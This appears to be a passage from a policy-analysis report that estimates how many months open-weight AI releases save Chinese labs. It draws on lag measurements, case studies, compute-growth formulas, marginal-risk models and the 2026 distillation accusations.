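| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open–closed, average | ECI | 3 | Epoch AI |
| 2023 to December 2025 | US–China, average | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Both: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | 8 | CAISI |
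| January to May 2026 | Open–closed, average | ECI | 4 (6 by the strict rule) | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | Open–closed | Public benchmarks; private ones | 4–6; 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| June 2026 | Both: GLM-5.2 | All of CAISI's tests; cybersecurity only | 6; 4 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Open–closed | Cybersecurity | 4–7 | AISI |
| July 2026 | Both: Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis; ECI | 1.2–1.6; 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
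| October 2026 | Open–closed: GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| 3 December 2026 | Both: Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis | 3.1 | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Open–closed: Amazon's Ergo, an American model | Artificial Analysis | 5.8 | Raschka |

### Whether the lags have shrunk

The US–China lag is much shorter than it was in 2023, but it has not shrunk steadily. Chinese labs took 14 months to pass GPT-4, 7.5 months to match GPT-4o and a little over 4 months to match o1-preview. They then took between 7.5 and 9.5 months to match o3. V4 Pro was 8 months behind in April 2026, GLM-5.2 was about 6 months behind in June and K3 was about 5 months behind in July.

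These figures come from different tests, which could account for some of the rises and falls in the lag. On ECI alone, the lag shows the same long-term fall, from 14 months for GPT-4 to roughly nine for o3 and five for K3. There is no good evidence that it has shrunk further since. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 37 to 49 days behind at its July launch, and K3.1 Pro was about 52 days behind at its October launch.

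The open–closed lag has changed much less. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. In the 2026 WeirdML study, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and then grew through the rest of the study period. K3 and K3.1 Pro have since narrowed it on at least one index.

The US–China lag and the open–closed lag have behaved differently because Western developers used to make many of the best open models. When the WeirdML team counted only Chinese open models, the lags hardly changed for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but they were clearly longer before then. Part of the fall in the US–China lag therefore came from Chinese developers catching up with Western developers of open models, which did not shorten the open–closed lag. Now that the best open models are Chinese, the two lags are almost the same, apart from the week or two between a model's hosted launch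 and the publication of its weights.

AISI's figures for the lag in cybersecurity fell between 2025 and July 2026. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months came from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese model, at launch, trails the best public American one by about five months across a broad range of skills. That estimate rests mostly on K3, because K3.1 Pro has no published ECI score. The lag may be under two months for everyday coding and agent work, but is more likely to be six to eight months for advanced mathematics, long cyberattacks and tests that developers haven't seen.

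## Turning the evidence into months saved

A lag of five months doesn't show how far behind Chinese labs would be without open releases. An analyst can estimate that gap in months by studying how earlier projects went, extending the trend from before the release, converting the release into an amount of computation, or borrowing a figure from another technology. Each method can go wrong in a different way.

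### Case studies and structured judgement

The most detailed case study is Ben Cottier's, done for Rethink Priorities in 2022. It examines how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper without publishing the weights. The study covers nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier recorded each model's dates, costs, team and published materials, and interviewed people who had trained large models. Cottier then estimated how much time a particular project saved by having a single item, such as the training code, or would have saved if that item had been public.

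The table gives the main estimates. Each interval is the range that Cottier thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

| Item | Who benefits | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
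| A large dataset and the code to prepare it, had these been public | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, two open models from 2022 | People adapting models to specific tasks | 0.5 months | 0–2 months |
| Knowledge of GPT-3 and what it could do | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months |

EleutherAI was then a group of mostly part-time volunteers building GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model than GPT-3. Meta was building OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

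Cottier's estimate for training settings is an example of "structured judgement". A researcher at an AI company said that finding good settings takes perhaps 10 per cent of a project's computation, and certainly between 1 and 30 per cent. Cottier had first guessed 35 per cent, and averaging the two figures, with three times as much weight on the researcher's, gave 16 per cent. Cottier then halved this, because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from another model's. By this estimate, publishing the settings saved about 8 per cent of the computation needed to copy GPT-3, with an interval of 1 to 20 per cent. The steps rest on judgement rather than measurement, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

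The two estimates for training code look very different, and Cottier attributes the gap to Meta's larger and more experienced team. But EleutherAI also worked on its code for about 14 months, while Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks. The estimates are closer as shares of project time, since the code would have saved EleutherAI about 14 per cent and Meta about 18 per cent. An analyst applying these figures to another lab may do better to use the percentage than the number of weeks.

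On this evidence, open weights are the least valuable item for anyone building a new frontier model. Cottier expected them to help people who write prompts or fine-tune models, but not to speed up capabilities that come from more pretraining. Other developers lacked computation and skilled engineers, which a finished model's weights don't supply. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for a typical project costs 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. The first comparable open weights arrived two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models. Cottier thought that even much earlier publication would have made little difference to those two labs.

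Knowledge of GPT-3 had the largest effect. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to build models of that size. Another researcher thought it had moved other labs in this direction about a year sooner. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, called GPT-3 impressive engineering but not a surprise. Cottier estimated that this knowledge saved six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months because outsiders knew little about either lab's plans.

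None of those six months came from open weights, because GPT-3 was closed. Nor did the GPT-3 paper cause most of the excitement. For six weeks after the paper appeared, searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of OpenAI's hosted service showed the model writing software. Rivals can learn what a model can do from a hosted service, so attributing the six months to open release would be a mistake.

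An analyst can apply the study to a new release by picking the case most like the rival. A leading Chinese lab has its own engineers and training code, so it resembles Meta in 2022 more than EleutherAI. If an American company publishes weights and training code, the Meta case suggests that the code would save the lab two weeks and the weights roughly nothing, or half a month in all.

That half-month could easily be too low today. The models in Cottier's study came before the first Llama and before reasoning models, when labs made little use of distillation. The study includes nothing like DeepSeek's later experiment with distilling R1. Cottier's judgement was sound for the period it covers, but the intervals describe uncertainty about 2020 to 2022, so they don't account for the error of applying the estimate to a different period.

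### Extrapolating a trend

A second approach is to extend the trend from before an event, find when it would have reached the same point, and subtract the actual date. Cottier did this for GPT-3, using training computation as the measure. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Cottier extended five trend lines from a public database of earlier models to see when each would have reached that figure.

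| Trend line | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 0.2 |
| All kinds of model, whole deep-learning era | 33 | 0.2 |
| All kinds of model, recent years only | 75 | 0.1 |
| Only unusually large models | 22 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 25 months. But these are mostly trends for typical models, and the most ambitious ones often used ten times as much computation as the trend. Cottier therefore also looked for the date at which the language-model trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's computation. That was late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3 appeared. The researcher who thought GPT-3 had moved other labs about a year early supplied a third figure, 12 months. Cottier combined the three:

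0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9,

or about 11 months early, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17.

The interval is too narrow. Cottier gave each of the three figures a margin of 10 months either way. If their errors are independent, the margin on the weighted average is

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months,

which gives the published range. But the 25-month and 2-month figures come from the same database, so their errors are not independent, as Cottier acknowledges. If all three erred together, the range would be 1 to 21 months. Even that leaves out one of the inputs, the 25 months that Cottier got from the trend lines. The average looks more certain than the evidence because it lies between two answers that disagree by almost two years.

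The 11-month figure also measures how far ahead of the trend GPT-3 arrived, not how much it sped up other labs, because a model can arrive early without changing other labs' plans. Cottier started from this figure to estimate the effect on Google and DeepMind, then lowered it to six months, partly because interest in large language models had been growing at such labs since 2018.

A rival state's gain should be converted into months using the rival's own trend. Moonshot had been gaining about 13.8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before Kimi K3. Suppose an American company publishes a strong model and Moonshot's next one scores 3 points above its trend. That gain is equal to 2.6 months of progress at Moonshot's earlier rate. The release may have caused the jump, but so could a new supply of chips, a better training method or a lucky set of test results. Moonshot's trend also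 includes the effects of every earlier release. If Moonshot had been learning from American models all along, its trend doesn't show how it would have progressed without them, and the method measures only what the latest release added.

The choice of trend line causes the most error. The five trend lines for GPT-3 came from one database and gave answers from 9 to 75 months. A reader who is shown only one of them can't see how much the answer depends on that choice.

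### Treating a release as extra computation

A release that makes training cheaper has the same effect as a larger supply of chips. Effective compute puts both on one scale. Suppose a rival's effective compute is E₀ today and grows by a factor g each year. It will reach the amount E* that some capability requires when

E₀ × gᵗ = E*, so t = ln(E*/E₀) / ln(g).

If a release multiplies the rival's effective compute by m, the rival starts from m × E₀ instead. The difference between the two dates is

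years saved = ln(m) / ln(g).

The target E* cancels out, so the number of months saved is the same for near and distant goals. With m = 1.5, the release saves 2.2 months if g = 9 and 4.4 months if g = 3. A rival that is improving quickly gains less time from the same help because it would soon have made up the difference on its own.

The growth factor g has two parts, and the first is growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models has grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, against 4.8 elsewhere. Counting only the largest Chinese model at each date gives 3.1, and another way of fitting the trend gives 3.5. These figures use data up to January 2025, and later evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that the gap in computing resources between the United States and China has stayed about the same.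 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending grows by a factor of three a year at OpenAI and four at Anthropic, so a Chinese rate of about three is still plausible.

The second part, better algorithms and data, is much less certain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of the evidence, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. This estimate is for the whole field, since there is no separate figure for Chinese labs. The table multiplies various rates of software progress by 2.9 and shows the months saved.

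| Software progress per year | g | m = 1.1 | m = 1.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 12.4 |
| 2× | 5.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 3× | 8.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 10× | 29 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 50× | 145 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

An analyst who counts only chips will use the top row and get an answer about three times as large as the one based on the best guess for software progress. Some estimates would shrink the answer further. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the California research institute MIRI, suggests that the computation needed to match an existing capability halves every two months. At that rate, m = 1.5 saves less than a month.

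These fast rates, however, were observed in a world with open releases. Followers can match an old capability with fewer resources partly because leaders have published methods and weights, and because followers can train on other models' outputs. In the formula, g should be the growth rate the rival would have had without the release in question. Using the observed rate makes g too high and underestimates the months saved, by an amount nobody has measured.

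The factor m depends on how the rival uses the release. If reuse removes a share r of the computation the rival needs, then m = 1/(1 − r). A frontier lab that wants a model requiring ten times as much computation as the released one can save at most a tenth, so m is at most 1.11, which saves about 0.6 months at g = 8.7. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's settings saved 8 per cent of the computation, which gives m = 1.09 and a saving of 0.5 months.

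Distillation could give a much larger m. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes, on weak evidence, that a lab can nearly match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computation. The saving varies widely between individual tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the equivalent saving in pretraining was several-fold on graduate-level science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Basing m on the mathematics test would greatly overstate the effect of the release. Most of this benefit doesn't require open weights, since a lab can buy answers from a hosted model.

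The formula also assumes that the same m applies at every level of capability, which isn't true for distillation. As Epoch AI points out, distillation lowers the cost of reaching abilities that an existing model has, but doesn't let a lab reach higher ones with the same computation. A lab copying a model two years ahead of it may have an m of 3 or more. As the lab approaches that model's level, m falls towards 1, and not all of the months it saved carry over to its next goal.

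Some improved methods bring larger gains in larger training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design with the Transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A published method may therefore bring a smaller gain to a lab with few chips than to the American lab that measured the gain.

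The formula overstates the saving for a model the rival can already afford to train. In the earlier example of a lab with a thousand A100 chips, reuse cut a 57-day training run by 90 per cent. That gives m = 10 and, at g = 8.7, a saving of almost 13 months. But the lab saved only 51 days, because it had enough chips to train the model in 57 days without reuse. The formula applies only when the rival has to wait for more chips or better methods before it can reach the capability at a tolerable cost.

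The months saved also depend on how much of a lab's research computing budget goes to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings to estimate this for two Chinese companies. The runs that produced released models took 22.6 per cent of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If reuse removed 90 per cent of the final runs and none of the other work, it would free about 20 per cent of MiniMax's budget and 11 per cent of Z.ai's. At g = 8.7, that would save MiniMax 1.3 months (m = 1.26) and Z.ai 0.7 months (m = 1.12). The shares measure spending rather than computing operations, and the error margins are wide.

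A release could save more if a lab could learn from it which experiments to skip. In that case, followers should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's share at 9.6 per cent in 2024, so MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai barely does. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, though that figure is a lower bound. Evidence from three companies is thin, but it gives little sign that followers can skip most of the experimenting.

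### Comparisons with other technologies

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied how companies copied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long, but in about half the cases it took either less than 40 per cent of the original time or longer than the original.

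If a developer took 18 months to take a model from first experiments to release, an imitator would need 12.6 months at the average ratio of 70 per cent, saving 5.4 months. The imitator would save 10.8 months at a ratio of 40 per cent and none at 100 per cent.

Mansfield and colleagues compared an imitator with the original innovator, but measuring the acceleration from a release requires comparing the rival with itself, with and without the weights. Their imitators could usually buy the product and take it apart, so their situation was closer to that of a lab with access to a hosted model. A rival would therefore get much of the 5.4 months even if the developer kept the weights private. A lab that only wants to use an open model can download it in a day and doesn't have to imitate anything.

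Mansfield's later survey of 100 American firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), found that rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of the product within about a year of its development. Secrecy delays the spread of information but doesn't stop it, so an estimate that treats unpublished methods as permanently secret will overstate how much publication helps rivals. Engineers in the AI industry change jobs often, which probably makes leaks faster, though fewer of them move between American and Chinese labs than between two firms in California.

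The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state catching up with help from a rival's secrets. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies' help. A committee of the US Congress had concluded in 1951 that the spies saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. Soviet scientists had also been working on their own design, lighter and more powerful than the American one. They tested it in September 1951, 25 months after the copy, which gives a rough check on these figures.

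If espionage saved two years of a programme that would otherwise have taken six, from 1945 to 1951, it cut the time by a third. That is close to Mansfield's 30 per cent, though probably by coincidence, because the two comparisons measure different things. Cutting an 18-month AI project by a third would save six months.

The bomb comparison fails because the Soviet Union's spies supplied instructions for making a bomb, while published weights are a finished product with few instructions for making the next one. Stolen training code and internal research notes would be a closer match. The Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and no design could shorten that work much. Chips are a similar constraint for Chinese labs today. If the supply of material determines when the work is finished, even a complete set of plans may save little time. Soviet scientists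 also repeated many of the calculations and measurements because they couldn't simply trust the stolen plans.

A more recent case comes from AI. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, impressed biologists in late 2020, months before DeepMind published its methods. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from the few details then public. According to Epoch AI, this took about seven months, and RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The team's paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's, so DeepMind's publication saved the team no time in reaching RoseTTAFold's accuracy. It may have saved others a good deal of time in gaining the remaining ten points, but we can't observe how long they would have taken without it.

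### Why statistical designs are weak here

Comparing Chinese labs' progress before and after Meta's Llama releases makes it hard to isolate Llama's effect, because other things changed at the same time. Chinese labs took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and about 7.5 to match GPT-4o, and Meta published several strong models in between. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also hired, bought chips and improved their methods during that time. The first Llama release presents the same problem. The United States restricted chip sales in October 2022, ChatGPT appeared in November, Llama followed in February 2023, and GPT-4 came out in March. Any change in the pace of Chinese progress that spring could have come from any of these four events.

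Adding a comparison country helps when an event affects one country and not another. The synthetic control method compares the affected country with a weighted average of several unaffected ones, with weights chosen so that the average closely tracks the affected country before the event. Any gap between the two after the event is the estimated effect. In a classic use, economists compared California after a tobacco-control programme with a weighted average of states that had no such programme.

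An open-weights release affects every country. Labs in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates could download Llama on the same day as labs in China, so a comparison with those countries would show only whether China gained more than they did. If Llama saved labs in every country four months, the estimated effect on China would be zero.

There are also too few countries to compare China with. Analysts usually test a synthetic control by repeating the calculation for each comparison country, as though the event had happened there, and checking whether the real case stands out. With J comparison countries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1). Perhaps six countries outside the United States and China have trained competitive language models, so even if China stood out from all six, the p-value would be 1/7, or about 0.14, which most researchers wouldn't accept as evidence of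 an effect.

Comparing labs within China gives more cases but has a worse problem, because the labs that built on Llama tended to be those that couldn't pretrain a strong model themselves and would probably have progressed more slowly anyway. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if Llama slowed them down. Knowledge also passes from labs that use a release to labs that don't, which shrinks the difference between them. A lab's internal records would be more informative than any of these designs. If a team had written down its schedule just before a release and revised it just after, the change would be close to a direct estimate of the time saved.

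### Combining the estimates

An analyst can add up the months saved in different parts of the same project, but should weigh two estimates of the total saving against each other instead of adding them.

Even savings in different parts of a project often overlap. Cottier's estimates for EleutherAI were two weeks for settings, two months for code and four weeks for data, which add up to about three and a half months. But published code usually contains the settings, and one volunteer can prepare data while another writes software. If all the work ran in parallel, the saving might be only the two months for code.

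With compute equivalence, we multiply the efficiency factors together before converting the result to months. If a release makes pretraining 1.11 times as efficient by one route and 1.25 times as efficient by a separate one, the combined factor is 1.39. But two routes to the same benefit should count only once. For example, a lab that continues training a released model gains little more from distilling it, because the lab already has most of the model's knowledge.

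Estimates can also share evidence even when they look different. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months early, then started from that figure to estimate its effect on Google and DeepMind at six months. Averaging the two would count the trend lines behind the first estimate twice.

Suppose an American company publishes a model with its code and a full technical report, and a leading Chinese lab is planning a training run ten times as large. The figures for the lab's gains are invented, but the steps apply to any release.

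1. Reusing the weights saves at most a tenth of the computation, so m is 1.11.
2. The report describes a method that makes training 1.25 times as efficient, and the lab didn't have it. The combined m is 1.39.
3. At g = 8.7, this saves 1.8 months. At g = 29, it saves 1.2.
4. The published code saves engineers two weeks, as Cottier estimated for Meta. If the lab's chips are waiting for the code, this adds 0.5 months. If the code would have been ready in time anyway, it adds nothing.
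5. Learning that such a model is possible adds nothing, because the lab would have learned it from a hosted version.
6. The total is between 1.2 and 2.3 months.

Mansfield's average would give a saving of 5.4 months on an 18-month project. Adding this to the total would count the same savings twice, since it covers them along with the savings available from a closed product. It can still be used to check the total. If the total had come to a year, either the inputs would be wrong or the release would be much more useful to an imitator than an ordinary product is.

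The six steps also separate the time saved by the weights from the time saved by the report. Without the report and the code, the weights would save the lab 0.6 months at g = 8.7, and less if it could have started from another open model.

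## Allowing for what the rival could get without the release

A release saves a rival only the time it would have waited for its next-best source. Suppose an American company publishes a model in January. A Chinese lab would have finished an equally good model of its own in November, but a French company plans to publish one in March. The American release saves the Chinese lab the two months until March, not the ten until November. Most methods of estimating the time saved compare a lab that has the release with the same lab working alone, so in this case they would tend to give ten months.

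An alternative model counts only if it would have appeared without the release, and developers react to one another's releases. Baidu, for example, cited DeepSeek as a motive for publishing Ernie 4.5, according to Epoch AI. If the French company is publishing in March only because the American one published in January, its model doesn't count, and the time saved goes back up to ten months.

The alternative also has to serve the same purpose as the released model. A hosted American model can write training text for a Chinese lab, but it can't replace downloaded weights for a ministry that wants to process secret documents on its own machines.

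### Marginal risk

In policy debates this rule is called marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In Commey's summary, they argue that analysts must measure an open model's risk against its substitutes. They also trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to the fact that users can customise them and developers can barely monitor them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, applied the same test in its July 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government to watch for growing risks rather than restrict such models at that time.

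The test can mislead when several developers decide separately. Suppose two American companies publish equally good models in the same week, and a rival would have waited ten months without either release. Each company can truthfully say its own release saved the rival no time, although the two together saved it ten months. A company judging its own release has to take the other's as given, but a government that can influence both should judge them together.

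### Several uncertain sources at once

A rival usually has several possible sources for a capability, and nobody knows when any of them will provide it. Commey's model gives each source its own constant rate of arrival. If the sources are independent, their rates add up to a total rate, λ, and the average wait for the first arrival is 1/λ.

For example, suppose a rival's own work has a rate of 0.5 a year, other developers' releases 0.3, and theft and leaks 0.15. Its own work alone would take 24 months on average. Together the three have a rate of 0.95 a year, which gives Commey's baseline wait of 12.6 months. (The split between the sources is invented.)

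The chance that the rival still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If a release provides a capability worth q, on whatever scale the analyst uses, and the rival can use it at once, the release adds on average

q × e^(−λt)

to what the rival would otherwise have at time t. With λ at 0.95, the release still adds 39 per cent of q after a year. With λ at 4, a value Commey uses in another example, it adds only 2 per cent, because by then the rival would almost certainly have found a substitute.

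The same set-up gives the average number of months saved. Commey doesn't state this result, but it follows in one step. A rival that needs a period ℓ to put the weights to use gains nothing before ℓ. After that, it gains at any moment when it would still have been waiting for a substitute. Adding up the chance of still waiting over all later moments gives

average saving = ∫ e^(−λt) dt, from t = ℓ to infinity, = e^(−λℓ) / λ.

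The table shows the saving in months.

| Rate of substitutes, λ (per year) | Weights usable at once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| 0.95 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A delay in adoption matters far more when substitutes arrive quickly. A six-month delay removes about a fifth of the saving in the top row and almost nine-tenths in the bottom row.

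Commey calls the rates illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured λ for a Chinese lab. The closest evidence is how long Chinese labs take to match closed American models, since the developers of those models withheld the weights. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need about eight months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which corresponds to a rate of 1.5 a year. If Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview and Moonshot had needed three months to put them to use, the saving under the formula would have been five and a half months. Moonshot would have had a model of that strength that much sooner, but the figure doesn't measure how much sooner it would have built its next one. If a released model is already behind the best Chinese models, λ is effectively infinite and the saving is zero.

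Withholding a model also delays defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Commey's baseline rate for them is 0.7 a year, or an average wait of 17 months without the release. One year after a release, the release still adds 50 per cent of q for defenders, against 39 per cent for the adversary. At these rates, withholding a model delays defenders for longer than it delays the state it is meant to hold back.

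### Where the assumptions fail

Adding the rates is correct only if the sources are independent. If two independent sources would each take 12 months on average, the rival waits an average of six months for the earlier one. If both depend on the end of the same chip shortage, they arrive together and the average wait is 12 months. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out common shocks of this kind. An analyst who adds the rates of sources that share such a shock will overestimate λ and underestimate how much time the release saves.

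A constant rate also means that a lab ten months into a project is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday. That assumption may be reasonable for theft, but not for a lab's own work. Suppose a lab is certain to finish its own model in three months and would need three months to adopt a released one. The release saves it no time, but the formula gives a saving of 1.1 months for an average wait of three months. The error is small when the wait is long. A lab certain to finish in 12.6 months would save 9.6 months, close to the formula's 10.0.

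In the model, a substitute is either adequate or useless, but many real ones are partly adequate. Suppose that without the release, the rival would get an AI model with 80 per cent of the released one's value in month 2 and one with its full value in month 12. If the rival can use the release at once, it gains the equivalent of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 months of the full capability. Treating the weaker model as adequate would give two months, and treating it as useless would give twelve.

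The rates may also change if developers withhold more. In Commey's model, each actor chooses how much effort to put into finding a substitute, and actors who value the capability more put in more. A lab that can download a good model for free has less reason to look elsewhere. Its rate would probably rise if free models were no longer released, so the rate observed while they are available may underestimate the rate without them.

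How much these problems matter depends on which sources contribute most. Suppose a rival's sources have a total rate of 4 a year and it needs three months to adopt a release, so that the release saves 1.1 months. If distillation from closed American models accounts for 1 of the 4 and the American companies stop it, a release would save 1.9 months. If distillation accounts for 3 of the 4, stopping it would raise the saving to more than nine months. Distillation is therefore the most important substitute to estimate accurately, and it is also the most disputed.

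### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models on an industrial scale to train their own, in breach of its terms. It accused Alibaba of the same in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives the numbers.

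| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and they cover different periods. They also leave out whatever the companies collected from other American developers.

The American government followed in September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. The agencies believe this allowed DeepSeek to understate its training costs, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited China's progress to self-reliance.

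Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. The documents show that distillation has spread from universities into industry. But most of the examples concern small models or narrow skills, so they are weak evidence of how much distillation helped China's best models.

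### Whether distillation explains China's progress

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing gives the official's claim little support. SCSP's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. If the agencies are right that extraction has gone on since 2024, the gap tripled between January and November 2025 while extraction was under way. The gap might have grown more without distillation, since American labs were also improving. SCSP concedes that the index can't separate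 gains due to distillation from gains due to Chinese engineering.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a more careful case for concern. They separate Chinese capabilities that rest on China's own chips, talent and data from those that derive from the United States, through means such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and it is relatively easy to fix. Those reasons can justify attention to distillation even if it isn't the main cause of China's progress.

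They mainly want to know what would happen if American companies agreed to slow down. The answer depends heavily on how much of a rival's progress comes from American models and how much from its own research. A rival that uses American models to train its own would slow down too once the American models stopped improving, while one that relies on its own research would keep going.

Lambert, who has trained open models with distilled data, doubts that distillation is crucial. Analyzing Anthropic's February accusation for Interconnects, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data in fine-tuning, so Lambert accepts that this much text could meaningfully improve a model. But he points out that using it well is a research problem in itself, and he doesn't expect the benefit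 to measurably change the lag.

Lambert may be too quick to call DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At his own range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models, with large gains on reasoning tests. The content of the exchanges is a better reason to discount them. According to Anthropic, some were for grading other answers and some for rewriting politically sensitive ones, and neither kind would teach a model much mathematics.

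Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, describes distillation as a way to make up for missing data. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for training examples written and checked by engineers and other experts. China has no comparable industry, Xu reported in Interconnected, and one team that tried Chinese suppliers found the quality poor. Independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore turned to American models, while labs inside large companies could use those companies' own data. Xu expects losing access to American models to be a temporary setback for the independents and to matter less to the other labs, because new companies can easily start supplying such data.

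Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba weakens part of this argument. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the labs inside big companies, but Anthropic's figure for Alibaba is more than twice its figure for MiniMax. If that figure is right, having a large parent company doesn't remove the appeal of distillation. Alibaba may still need distillation less, since a lab can prefer the cheapest source of data without depending on it.

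### Testing the argument from reinforcement learning

The best technical reason to doubt that distillation is decisive is that training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which a teacher's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. A rival might use answers from American models to get started, but it has to do the later training itself.

The argument is strong for problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from any teacher, and it learned to reason. R1-Zero's main run took about five days longer than R1's, which started from examples. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a strong lab loses little time by doing without a teacher.

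A lab can also write its own starting examples. It has its model attempt each problem many times, keeps the correct answers and fine-tunes the model on them. Suppose it wants as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1, or about 4 billion tokens, and its model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. It then has to generate 400 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight in use. With 37 billion weights in use, as in R1, the job takes

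2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²² operations,

which is under 1 per cent of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for training R1. Chips work less efficiently when generating text than in training, so the share of chip time would be higher, but a leading lab could still afford it.

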